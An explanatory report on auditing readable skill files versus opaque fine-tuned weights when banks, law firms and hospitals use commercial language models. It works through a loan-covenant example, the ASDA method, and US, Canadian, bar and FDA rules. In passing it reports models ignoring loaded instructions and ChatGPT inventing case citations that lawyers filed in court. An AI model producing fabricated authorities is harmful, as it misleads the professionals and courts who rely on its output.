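# Auditing instruction files and fine-tuned weights when commercial language models are used in finance, law and healthcare

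## Instruction files, model weights and what an audit has to establish

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. Developing a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by an international group of experts. So a bank, law firm or hospital will normally use a commercial model, which a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs and offers as a service. Such a model contains a good deal of general information about lending or medicine, but nothing about how a particular bank defines earnings.

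The firm can supply that missing knowledge by writing instructions that the model reads while it works, or by having the vendor train the model further on the firm's own examples. Either can change what the model produces, but an auditor can read the instructions and can't read the numbers that make up a trained model. This is the basic argument for preferring instructions in a regulated business.

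### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model contains layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the mistake less likely, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. The result is an enormous set of numbers. No single number stands for "leave out one-off gains", and nobody can read the set as a list of rules. With many commercial models, the firm sends requests and gets answers back without ever holding the weights, an arrangement the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "closed-weight".

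Fine-tuning trains a model further on a much smaller, more specific set of examples. According to *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for customers, the customer writes and uploads a file of example prompts, each paired with the desired answer. The file must contain at least ten examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50 good ones. The customer then picks a base model, which is the vendor's model before fine-tuning, and OpenAI runs the training. The sample job in the guide finished about fifteen minutes after it was created. The result is a new model with its own identifier, beginning "ft:", which the customer uses in its requests in place of the base model's name.

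A bank might fine-tune a model on fifty past loan reviews in which its analysts left one-off gains out of earnings. If the training works, the new model leaves them out too. An auditor can read the fifty reviews, but no one can find where the weights encode the new behavior. Nor can anyone tell by inspecting the weights whether the model learned to leave out all one-off gains or only, say, profits on property sales, a narrower rule that would fit the same fifty reviews.

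OpenAI is closing this service in stages, and its *Deprecations* page lists the dates. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

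### What a skill file contains

Written instructions can be as simple as a paragraph pasted in before a question. The more organised form is the skill file, which a model loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the format as Agent Skills and published it as an open standard in December 2025. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (Anthropic, 2025) compares a skill to an onboarding guide for a new hire.

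Here is an example that will recur. A loan covenant is a condition that a borrower has to go on meeting after it has the money, and a breach can give the lender the right to demand early repayment. Suppose a bank's policy caps a borrower's net debt (its borrowings minus its cash) at 3.5 times its yearly earnings, and the bank wants a model to run the test. The file below is invented, but its layout follows Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published definition of the format. A skill is a folder, and the folder must contain a file with the name SKILL.md:

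```
---
name: testing-debt-covenants
description: Tests whether a borrower's net debt is within the
  limit in credit policy. Use when a user asks about a debt
  covenant or supplies a borrower's accounts for review.
---

1. Take net debt and earnings from the latest annual accounts.
   For definitions, read references/definitions.md.
2. Use earnings as reported.
3. Run scripts/ratio.py to divide net debt by earnings.
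4. If the ratio is above 3.5, report a breach.
```

The header between the dashed lines contains a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The numbered lines are the instructions. The same folder also contains a reference document with the bank's definitions and a script, which is a short piece of ordinary code.

At the start of a session, the model receives only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request arrives, the model compares it with the descriptions and decides whether to load the instructions of any skill that seems to fit. This decision is called triggering. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of about 138,000 skill files, calls the description the "primary routing mechanism". Triggering can fail, for instance when an analyst words a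 covenant question in a way that the description does not cover. A user can also call a skill by name, which takes the decision away from the model (Destefanis, *Authoring Agent Skills*, 2026).

Loading continues in stages after that. Anthropic's documentation page *Agent Skills* describes a user asking Claude to extract and summarise the text of a PDF. Claude starts with one line about a PDF skill, which matches the request, so it opens the SKILL.md file with an ordinary file-reading command. The instructions mention a second document on filling in forms, which Claude never opens because the task involves no forms. The covenant skill's definitions could go unread in the same way if the model proceeds as if the meaning of "net debt" were obvious. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* also warns that Claude may read only the first part of a document when the link to it is inside another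 reference document, and advises authors to link everything directly from SKILL.md.

The model normally runs a script without reading its code and gets back only the result. The script ratio.py is included because it divides one number by another the same way on every run. It is a small example of a validator script, which is code that checks or computes part of the output. It does not determine which earnings figure goes in.

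So the model may not read everything in the folder. An auditor who has read every page knows what the model could have loaded in a given session, but not what it actually loaded.

*From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) examines 238 instruction files from popular public code repositories. About three quarters contained task instructions such as numbered steps, and 39% contained explicit rules. Only 1.3% referred to an industry standard or specification. A compliance department would presumably cite more of these, so the last figure is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. It does suggest that a firm can't rely on a public instruction file to include the regulatory references it needs.

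### A recorded change

Skill files are ordinary text, so a firm can keep them under version control, as programmers do with code. Version control software stores each saved version of a set of files, along with who saved it, when, and a short note on why. Programmers call each saved change a commit.

Say the bank's credit committee decides that earnings should no longer include one-off gains, such as the profit on selling an office building. Someone edits the second instruction, and the system keeps this:

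```
Author:  J. Marsh, Credit Policy
Date:    3 March 2026
Note:    Exclude one-off gains (credit committee, 26 February)

- 2. Use earnings as reported.
+ 2. Use earnings as reported, minus any one-off gains.
```

The minus sign marks the line that went out and the plus sign the line that came in. Now take a borrower with net debt of 84 million and reported earnings of 25 million, of which 2 million was a one-off gain. Under the old wording the sum is

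84 ÷ 25 = 3.36

which is below 3.5, and the borrower passes. Under the new wording earnings are 23 million, and

84 ÷ 23 = 3.65

which is a breach. The borrower's accounts are the same in both cases, and so is the model. One line of text decides whether the bank can call in the loan.

A year later, an auditor can open the history and recover the exact wording of the file on any given day. The bank can also give one version of the files a fixed label so that everybody can refer to it. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (Bouzinier and Etin, 2026) describes one such version, release v0.2.5 of a public repository. The repository contains the skills that an AI assistant used to draft and review annotations in a project on genetics papers.

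The header of a skill file can include an author and a version number, but both are optional and entered by hand. A file can go through a dozen edits and still be labeled "1.0". The commit history is more reliable because the version control software adds an entry every time someone commits a change.

An auditor may well find that a file with a complete change history still contains bad instructions. Hong and colleagues collected 1,295 commits for their 238 files and found that 142 of the files had changed at least once since their first version. They then looked for 26 kinds of departure from recommended practice, such as instructions with no step for checking the result, and found that later edits rarely removed these faults. They detected most of the faults with a language model that made a fair number of mistakes, so the individual counts are rough.

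### Four questions for an audit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with the relevant standards, policies or procedures. For a model working from a skill file, that definition bundles together several questions that need different evidence:

1. What instruction did the system have?
2. Who approved the instruction?
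3. Did the system obey it?
4. Was the result right?

An auditor can find the instruction by reading the file, which after March 3 contained an instruction to subtract one-off gains. The auditor still needs evidence that the model loaded the file for the loan in question. Loading the file takes a command, so a log of the model's commands can provide that evidence. The fine-tuned model has no equivalent line to look up, so the auditor has to guess from the fifty training examples what rule the model learned.

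The file and its history are only partial evidence of approval. The commit shows that J. Marsh saved the change and that the note refers to a committee meeting, but not that the committee approved this wording or that Marsh had the authority to put it into use. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that engineering tools keep good technical records but often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. They imagine a bank whose fine-tuned assistant answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its guidance, and the underwriters later find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for that customer's income. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which standing instructions were active and what approvals covered the release. In many firms, they write, those facts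 are scattered across configuration files and email threads. Even if the bank had them all in one place, it would still have to find out whether the advice had followed its own mortgage policy.

Reading the file can't show whether the model obeys it. Destefanis calls a skill "inert text until a model reads it", and the model may skip an instruction however firmly it is worded. If the system reports a ratio of 3.36 and a pass on March 4, it has ignored the second instruction, but the file is the same as if the system had followed it. Obedience is unusually easy to check in the covenant case because the two wordings lead to opposite verdicts. With net debt of 70 million, the ratio would be 2.80 or 3.04. The borrower would pass either way, so the verdict alone wouldn't show whether the model had subtracted the gain.

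A system can follow an instruction and still get the wrong result, because the instruction itself may be wrong. Suppose this borrower's signed agreement counts one-off gains as earnings, and the bank's new policy overlooked that. A system that follows the file will then report a breach that hasn't happened, while one that ignores the instruction will get the correct answer by accident.

Reviews often check only whether the model followed its instructions, sometimes deliberately. In the genetics project, the AI assistant used a skill to draft nine items of evidence from two papers. A human reviewer approved one as drafted, approved three with minor flags, and edited the other five. Bouzinier and Etin state that the reviewer was an expert in data curation, not genetics, and checked that each item was faithful to the source paper and fitted the required format, but not whether the underlying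 genetics was sound.

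## The argument that readable files can be audited and fine-tuned weights cannot

In March 2026 a research team published ASDA (Automated Skill Distillation and Adaptation), a method for improving a language model's financial reasoning with skill files instead of fine-tuning. The team recommends it to firms in finance, law and healthcare that use commercial models, arguing that people in those firms can read, approve and update the files. Other researchers have made similar arguments. The ASDA paper gives the fullest version and includes an experiment, but the experiment is relevant to only part of the argument.

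### How ASDA writes its files

ASDA needs a student, which is the model that the firm wants to improve, and a teacher, which is usually a stronger model. In the main experiment the student was Claude Haiku 3.5 and the teacher was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions came from FAMMA, a set of finance problems that researchers use to compare models. The process has five steps:

1. The student answers several hundred training questions.
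2. The teacher looks at the answers that the student got wrong and diagnoses the mistakes.
3. The teacher groups the mistakes by subfield of finance and by type of error.
4. The teacher writes skill files for the most common groups. The files contain procedures to follow, templates for code and worked examples.
5. The student tries again with the files, and the teacher revises them to deal with the mistakes that remain. A revision survives only if it passes a test.

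The team calls the first four steps the warm-up, and it repeated the fifth up to three times. The training questions come with correct answers but no worked solutions, so the teacher has to infer where the student's reasoning went wrong. In the earlier covenant test, a teacher might notice that the student keeps dividing total borrowings by earnings, and write a file whose first instruction is to subtract cash from borrowings. Each run of the process produces between 10 and 30 files.

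### What the files did for accuracy

For arithmetic, the team used 448 questions for training and a separate 300 for the test. It also trained on 378 questions that needed no arithmetic. The table shows the percentage of test questions each student answered correctly.

| Student and type of question | No files | Warm-up files | After two rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5, arithmetic | 41.00 | 49.67 | 58.33 |
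| Haiku 3.5, other | 49.21 | 51.98 | 55.16 |
| Haiku 4.5, arithmetic | 64.67 | 69.67 | 70.66 |
| Haiku 4.5, other | 57.14 | 56.35 | 58.74 |

The biggest gain took Haiku 3.5 from 123 correct answers out of 300 to 175 (58.33%). GEPA and ACE, two rival methods that also improve a model's instructions without changing its weights, reached only 42.33% and 44.30%. A third round of revision lowered the arithmetic score to 54.33%, and the score on the other questions fell back to 51.98%. The team attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the files had begun to fit quirks of the training questions. The team seems to have used these same test scores to justify stopping after two rounds. If so, 58.33% is the best of several results on one set of questions and probably slightly overstates the model's accuracy.

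The improvement is still large, but the student got 125 questions wrong even with the files, and the newer Haiku 4.5 did better without any. Haiku 4.5 also gained much less from its own files, and the warm-up files made it slightly worse on the non-arithmetic questions. The team examined sample cases in which files had turned a right answer into a wrong one. This usually happened because the model elaborated beyond what the question required and then revised a correct judgment. ASDA loads every file for a subfield at once, so the student got extra guidance even on questions it could already answer. A firm that lets the model pick individual files can't assume it will see the same gains or the same errors.

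The team estimates that the warm-up for arithmetic, which reached 49.67%, took about six hours and cost about $13 at March 2026 prices. The estimate excludes the two rounds of revision that produced the 58.33%. It also excludes the time people need to supply hundreds of questions with reliable answers, and an hour of a compliance officer's time could easily cost more than $13.

### Four premises, and the evidence for them

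The argument for using ASDA in a regulated firm has four premises:

1. Domain experts can review the files.
2. Compliance staff can certify the files against the firm's policy.
3. Engineers can keep the files under version control and regenerate them when the vendor upgrades the model.
4. The firm has no opaque, fine-tuned weights to revalidate.

The experiment measured accuracy on one benchmark with one family of student models. No credit officer, compliance team or auditor took part, and the researchers did not compare the files with a fine-tuned model. The files written for Haiku 3.5 made Haiku 4.5 worse at arithmetic, but when the researchers ran the process again for Haiku 4.5, the new files improved its arithmetic. This gives some support to the claim about regeneration. The accuracy scores don't show whether an expert could understand either set of files.

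Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* that skills turn a hospital's local procedures into something that clinicians can help write and others can inspect. They collected 557 healthcare skills from a public platform. Half were no longer than 647 tokens, roughly a page, so a doctor could read one in a few minutes. But the language model used to classify the skills labelled only 163 as including a disclaimer or a statement of scope. A reviewer would have to guess the intended use of any of the others before deciding whether it was safe.

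In *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026), two expert reviewers with backgrounds in medical research rated each of 75 research skills, choosing among four verdicts that ran from "Production Ready" to "Reject". They gave different verdicts on 48 of the 75. Their numerical scores also agreed poorly, at 0.300 on a scale where 1 means that both gave every skill the same score. They differed on only one of the 15 skills for designing study protocols, but on all 15 for academic writing. The set-up may have added to the disagreement, since the reviewers recorded their ratings on different forms and two people shared one of the reviewing roles. However, the reviewers ran the skills and looked at the output, which should have made judging easier than reading alone. Experts can therefore review such files, but a bank that relies on one expert's approval might have got a different verdict from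 another expert.

A file may also be readable without any person having read it. In ASDA, a model writes the files. *GuideSkill* (2026), a system that turns clinical guidelines into skills, uses models to write and revise the skills. Its developers acknowledge that involving physicians could make the skills more clinically valid but would take more time and effort.

ASDA's own files show why that effort could be worthwhile. Some FAMMA questions contain text garbled by scanning software. The team warns that files built from those questions can contain instructions for repairing bad figures, which cause errors when the figures are correct. An accountant reading the files would have a fair chance of spotting such an instruction. In fine-tuned weights, the same behavior would be invisible until it produced a wrong answer. This is probably the best practical argument for the files, but it holds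 only if somebody reads them.

Certifying a file against policy takes more than approving its wording. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *Policy-as-Skill*, favor versioned policy files but do not treat a plain-language instruction as an enforceable control. Their skills add requirements to the instruction, such as what evidence a decision needs, when a person must review it and what the system must record. They tested this approach with a small Gemma model on 600 tasks based on simplified or invented policies. With audit checks on, the system recorded every field on their list for reconstructing a decision, but its decisions matched the reference answers only 53.8% of the time.

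One expert had set those reference answers, and the researchers had studied the same tasks while developing the system, so the accuracy figure is uncertain. It is not a reliable estimate for a bank with a stronger model. But it does show that the two measures can differ widely, so a firm could keep flawless records of a wrong decision.

### A readable file and an opaque reader

Whether a firm fine-tunes the vendor's model or gives it a skill file, most of the system is still the vendor's unreadable weights, and the model that reads the file is as opaque as a fine-tuned one. The claim that files are easier to audit therefore applies only to what the firm adds to the base model. An audit of the whole system must also cover what the model does with that addition.

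In the covenant example, an auditor of the added layer can establish that from March 3 the file contained an instruction to subtract one-off gains. Suppose a borrower's accounts list 2 million of "other income", and the file has no instruction on whether to treat such income as one-off. The model then has to classify it using what it learned about accounting in training, and the auditor cannot tell from the file how it will do so.

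One of ASDA's side experiments suggests that this unwritten part is large. The team used Haiku 3.5 as its own teacher, so no stronger model contributed any knowledge. Its arithmetic score still rose to 47.33%, a gain about three quarters as large as the one from the warm-up with the stronger teacher. The team concludes that the student already had much of the relevant knowledge and that the files helped it apply that knowledge reliably. If so, the files prompt the model to use knowledge they don't contain, and an auditor can't review that knowledge by reading them.

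*Learning without training* (2025) shows that text placed before a question, such as a skill file, can affect part of a model exactly as a particular change to its weights would. For example, suppose a connection has a weight of 2 and receives an input of 3, so it passes on 6. If adding a skill file makes earlier parts of the model send it 3.6 instead, it passes on 7.2. Changing the weight to 2.4 and keeping the input at 3 would also give 7.2.

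A real layer has a whole table of weights, W. Write z for the list of numbers that enters it without the file and z′ for the list that enters with the file. The equivalent change to the weights is

ΔW = W(z′ − z)zᵀ ÷ (zᵀz)

where zᵀ is z written as a row, and zᵀz is the sum of its squared entries. Add ΔW to W, apply the result to z, and out comes Wz′, which is what the layer would have produced with the file present. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a matching result for a full block of the kind used in Google's Gemma models, provided that certain intermediate values aren't zero. (A block is one of the repeated units that make up such a model.)

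This equivalence is limited because the model never actually changes its weights. The equivalent change also differs for each token and disappears when the file is removed, whereas fine-tuning alters the weights for every request. A firm can return to the vendor's original model by deleting the skill file. However, the mathematics shows that being able to read an instruction does not let an auditor follow it all the way to the answer. Once the model has processed the text, the instruction's effect is a shift in a great many numbers, which an auditor cannot read any more than the numbers left by fine-tuning.

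This weakens the premise about revalidation. A firm that uses skill files has no fine-tuned weights, but it still has a system to validate. A reviewer could have approved every warm-up file that ASDA wrote for Haiku 4.5 without being able to tell from the text that the files would lower the model's non-arithmetic score. An auditor can test such a system much as they would test a fine-tuned model, by running cases with known answers and checking the outputs.

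Editing an instruction file still requires less testing than fine-tuning, which can change the answer to any request. If the bank edits only the instructions in its covenant file, requests that never load the file should be handled as before, so the bank can concentrate its tests on the requests that do.

### What professionals say they lack

Interviews give some idea of whether readable instructions would meet the needs of people in these fields. For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (2025), Hu, Yao and Lu interviewed 24 professionals from fields including law and healthcare, recruited between July and September 2024. The participants couldn't trace an answer to the data behind it, and they didn't know whether the model's developer, the company providing it, their employer or they themselves would be liable for a bad one. Many disguised or removed details before typing a question, then treated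 every answer as an unverified draft. An analyst complained that the tools were "just adding to my 'auditing' workload".

A skill file would give staff an agreed procedure in place of private workarounds, but it wouldn't trace an answer to its sources or settle who is liable. One participant, a corporate counsel, said the company had no formal AI policy yet, which leaves a compliance team with nothing to certify a file against. The interviews took place before Agent Skills existed, so none of the participants was judging the format.

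Some of what lawyers want favors instruction files over fine-tuning. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), an interview study with legal experts, one participant required a ban on training outside models with the firm's data. Fine-tuning a vendor's model on client documents would break such a ban. An instruction file need not contain any client's data, though the documents under review still go to the vendor with each request. Another participant didn't trust AI to check itself and insisted on human verification, which would still be needed with an instruction file.

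In finance, readability seems to matter only once a system is accurate and compliant. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025. They found that a system lacking either accuracy or compliance was a liability however transparent it was. Once both were in place, ease of understanding affected whether people trusted the system and used it. By that ordering, a model that gets 58% of its sums right would be a liability even if its files were perfectly clear.

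ASDA's evidence is a better score on the usual kind of benchmark, which might not be enough either, at least in hospitals. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build, install or use healthcare AI in the United States, and concluded that the usual benchmarks miss much of what safe use depends on, such as whether clinicians trust the system to the right degree and whether it fits the way they work.

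The ASDA team acknowledges that its method works best when mistakes fall into clear groups and the task follows a well-defined procedure. This fits the results, in which Haiku 3.5 gained 17.33 percentage points on arithmetic and 5.95 on everything else. The team suggests trying legal and tax reasoning next because they are also structured and procedural.

A good deal of professional work depends on knowledge that isn't written down. In *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, Avini and Trez (2026) argue that most of the knowledge that makes a company effective is undocumented and sits in chat threads, voice notes and exceptions that people remember but never recorded. "Most" is hard to measure, and they are arguing for their own architecture, but anyone who has started a new job will recognize the description. The covenant file can set the limit at 3.5, but a senior lender's sense of when to forgive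 a borrower who slips to 3.6 may not be in any document, and a reviewer can't approve it until someone writes it down.

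## What the rules in finance, law and healthcare require a firm to show

Regulators in finance, law and healthcare mostly look at what a firm uses a system for and who could be harmed if it fails. Few of their rules depend on whether the firm adapted the model with written instructions or by changing its weights. The main exceptions are lawyers' duty of confidentiality, which makes training on client documents hard to justify, and a threshold in EU law that only very large training runs would reach.

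### US bank guidance and its footnote on generative AI

From 2011, US banks followed a supervisory letter, SR 11-7, when they built and checked their models. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

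The guidance defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. A formula for estimating a borrower's chance of default is a clear example. The definition is narrower than the one from 2011, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. It excludes simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic rule-based software (programs that apply fixed rules and give the same output for the same input) that isn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

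In the covenant example, the script that divides net debt by earnings is simple arithmetic and falls outside the definition. So does a program that reports a breach whenever the ratio exceeds 3.5. A skill file also consists of rules, but that doesn't exclude it, because a language model has to interpret them and the software is therefore not deterministic. The model could treat the same line of "other income" as one-off on Monday and as recurring on Tuesday.

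A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because, according to the agencies, these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". (Agentic AI carries out actions, such as running commands or making payments.) It leaves the bank to decide, through its own risk management and governance, what controls such a tool needs. A language model is generative whether it is fine-tuned or works from a skill file, so SR 26-2 gives a bank no reason to prefer either approach. If the skill file includes an instruction to use the bank's default formula, the guidance still covers the formula.

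SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and a bank that departs from it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

A bank that has to design its own controls for a language model may well borrow from the guidance anyway. One useful idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who have relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get a model changed. J. Marsh wrote the March 3 edit, so someone else would have to challenge it, with an understanding of how lenders define earnings and the authority to stop the new instruction's release.

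A skill file probably makes this kind of challenge easier. A credit officer with no training in machine learning can read "minus any one-off gains" and object that some loan agreements count those gains. With a fine-tuned model, the officer would have no such line to read. But the guidance also describes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened, and reading a skill file can't replace that comparison.

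SR 26-2 comes closest to addressing the choice between instruction files and fine-tuning in its section on vendor products. The section acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still calls on the bank to understand the product's design and performance and to validate and monitor the product. When the bank customizes a vendor's model to fit its business, sound practice includes documenting, justifying and evaluating the adjustments.

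That wording applies by analogy to a language model, and it fits both a skill file and a fine-tuning job. The March 3 commit documents the bank's adjustment almost perfectly, and its note about the credit committee partly justifies the change. It contains no evaluation, because a commit doesn't show whether the system's verdicts improved. A fine-tuned model can also have a decent paper trail, with the training examples, the job record and a memo on why the bank wanted the change.

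### What bank examiners can still ask for

The agencies know that they have left a gap. The OCC's April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. No such request appears in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2, or its *2026 News Releases* (2026), which runs to December 4. American Banker's article on the April guidance, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, concludes that bankers have to sort out many of their concerns about AI for themselves.

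On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "Super Intelligence". Following a recent executive order, the OCC (2026) uses this term for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Its sixteen components include testing, documentation and auditability, and independent challenge.

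The framework creates no new duties. Banks are under no expectation to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank's lawyers will read it all the same, since it gives a fair idea of what an examiner may ask. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may document before it deploys a system and again after a material change:

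- what the system is for and what it is not for
- who or what may start it
- which data and other systems it may reach
- which actions it may take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it.

A skill file is a good place to record much of this. The covenant file's header already briefly states its purpose, and the bank could add that the file doesn't apply to property loans, for example. Writing down these limits doesn't guarantee that the system stays within them. An instruction not to open payroll records is weaker evidence of this than an access control that makes the records unreachable.

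A bank has to decide what counts as a "material change." The March 3 edit altered one line and turned a pass into a breach, which looks material by any sensible reading. A fine-tuning job that only taught the model to put dates in the bank's preferred format might not be. The OCC emphasizes consequences. It suggests that a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

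State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). By June, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). So a bank that marks its covenant tool "out of scope" should still expect questions about it.

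Some of those questions will rest on binding law. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a December 2026 article for internal auditors, describes the duties that still apply despite the footnote. A tool that handles private customer data has to meet federal information security standards. A vendor's assistant is a third-party relationship under 2023 guidance, which the agencies proposed to revise in September 2026; they extended the comment period in November. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons under Regulation B, a federal rule on fair lending.

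Regulation B entitles a customer who is refused credit to the reason that actually decided the case, but a skill file shows only the reason that should have decided it. Suppose a file tells the system to recommend refusal when an applicant's debts exceed 40% of income. The system recommends refusing a customer, and the bank sends a letter giving high debt as the reason. The letter is wrong if the model misread the application or gave weight to an employment gap that the file never mentioned. An auditor could recalculate the debt ratios in a sample of refusals. This would reveal the error if the customer's ratio was really 35%, but not if it was 45% and the system would have refused the customer for the employment gap anyway.

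Regulatory Council suggests looking for four records for each use of AI: an entry in the bank's inventory, monitoring results with set thresholds, a due diligence file on the vendor, and a record of who approved the use and on what basis. The article adds that an approval given before the vendor updated its model is not evidence of current oversight. A credit committee's approval of a skill file could therefore be out of date even if the file has not changed since.

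### Canada's guideline and US broker-dealers

Canada's Guideline E-23, by contrast, explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027, so Canadian banks and insurers are still preparing for it as of December 2026.

The guideline calls for an inventory of models, a risk rating for each, independent review, and monitoring until the firm retires the model. It also covers models from outside vendors. Its definition of a model includes any assumptions or techniques that turn input data into results, and a skill file directly affects that process. A Canadian bank therefore can't exclude its covenant tool on the grounds that it is too novel. The guideline is best read as requiring the bank to inventory and review the file, the script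 and the vendor's model together. A firm that listed only the skill file, because it wrote that part, would leave out the vendor's model, whose behavior is the most uncertain.

FINRA, an industry body, oversees US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Its Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a supervisory system and written procedures reasonably designed to keep it within the law. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA adds no new rules but suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people check the results.

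A supervisory procedure in FINRA's sense has to set out what people at the firm do: who reviews the output, how often, and what happens when they find a problem. A skill file can look like such a procedure, but it isn't one. A firm could write an excellent skill file for drafting customer emails and still have no procedure for supervising the emails.

The rules on communications also apply to the finished text. A qualified supervisor generally has to approve material for more than 25 retail investors before the firm uses it, and federal rules require firms to keep business communications for at least three years. Approving the instructions that produced a mailing, or fine-tuning the model on approved mailings, would not obviously count as approving the mailing itself.

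### Lawyers' duties

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of professional conduct, which the states adapt and enforce. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but state bodies have reasoned similarly, as Texas's ethics committee did in Opinion 705 in February 2025.

On competence, the ABA opinion calls for a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do. Lawyers needn't become AI experts, but they must verify the tool's output, and how thoroughly depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses a tool to summarize many long contracts. The lawyer might not have to read every contract if he or she had earlier tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate when compared with the documents.

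That example helps firms because it lets a test replace some of the lawyer's reading of the contracts. It is also demanding, because the test covers only the tool as it behaved on a particular day, with a particular model and instructions. If the firm then adds a line about indemnity clauses to the skill file, or the vendor swaps the model, the lawyer has less reason to trust the summaries. The text of the skill file plays no part in the example, so a lawyer who had read it carefully but never tested the tool would have no equivalent reason to skip the contracts.

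Instruction files and fine-tuning raise different confidentiality issues. The main risk the opinion describes is that "self-learning" tools, which learn from what users type, might later reveal it to someone else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting the client's information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. The risk also applies to tools that only one firm uses, because information from one client's matter could appear in work for another.

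Fine-tuning on client documents raises the same problem and makes it harder to fix. The firm can't identify which weights hold a client's information, so it can't remove only those weights or block access to them for lawyers on the other side of an internal barrier. To remove the information, it would have to delete the whole fine-tuned model. A firm can usually leave client facts out of a skill file. If a file does need a client's negotiating positions, the firm can restrict it to the team on that matter and delete it afterward.

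Under the duty of supervision, a law firm's managers must set clear policies on the use of generative AI, and supervising lawyers must ensure that staff follow them and are suitably trained. Two court decisions from 2025 suggest that evidence of these measures can matter. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case after court filings cited authorities that ChatGPT had invented. She did not sanction their firm because she found that it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, the High Court in London warned that in future cases of this kind it would ask whether the leaders of firms and chambers had taken practical steps to prevent misuse.

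A skill file that tells the model to "verify every citation" might help show that a firm took the risk seriously. But the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible to the court for the citations in it. Some US judges also require lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI, and the wording of these requirements varies by court. A lawyer can't base such a certification on an instruction that the model may have ignored.

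### Clinical software that a doctor can check

In the United States, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Federal law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings.
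2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, and not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on these conditions. In the 2022 version, it read the third condition as requiring software to offer more than one option. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

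Readable instructions seem well suited to meeting the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its logic works, what data it is based on, and how well it performed in validation. The professional should also be able to see the patient information relevant to the recommendation and tell whether any is missing.

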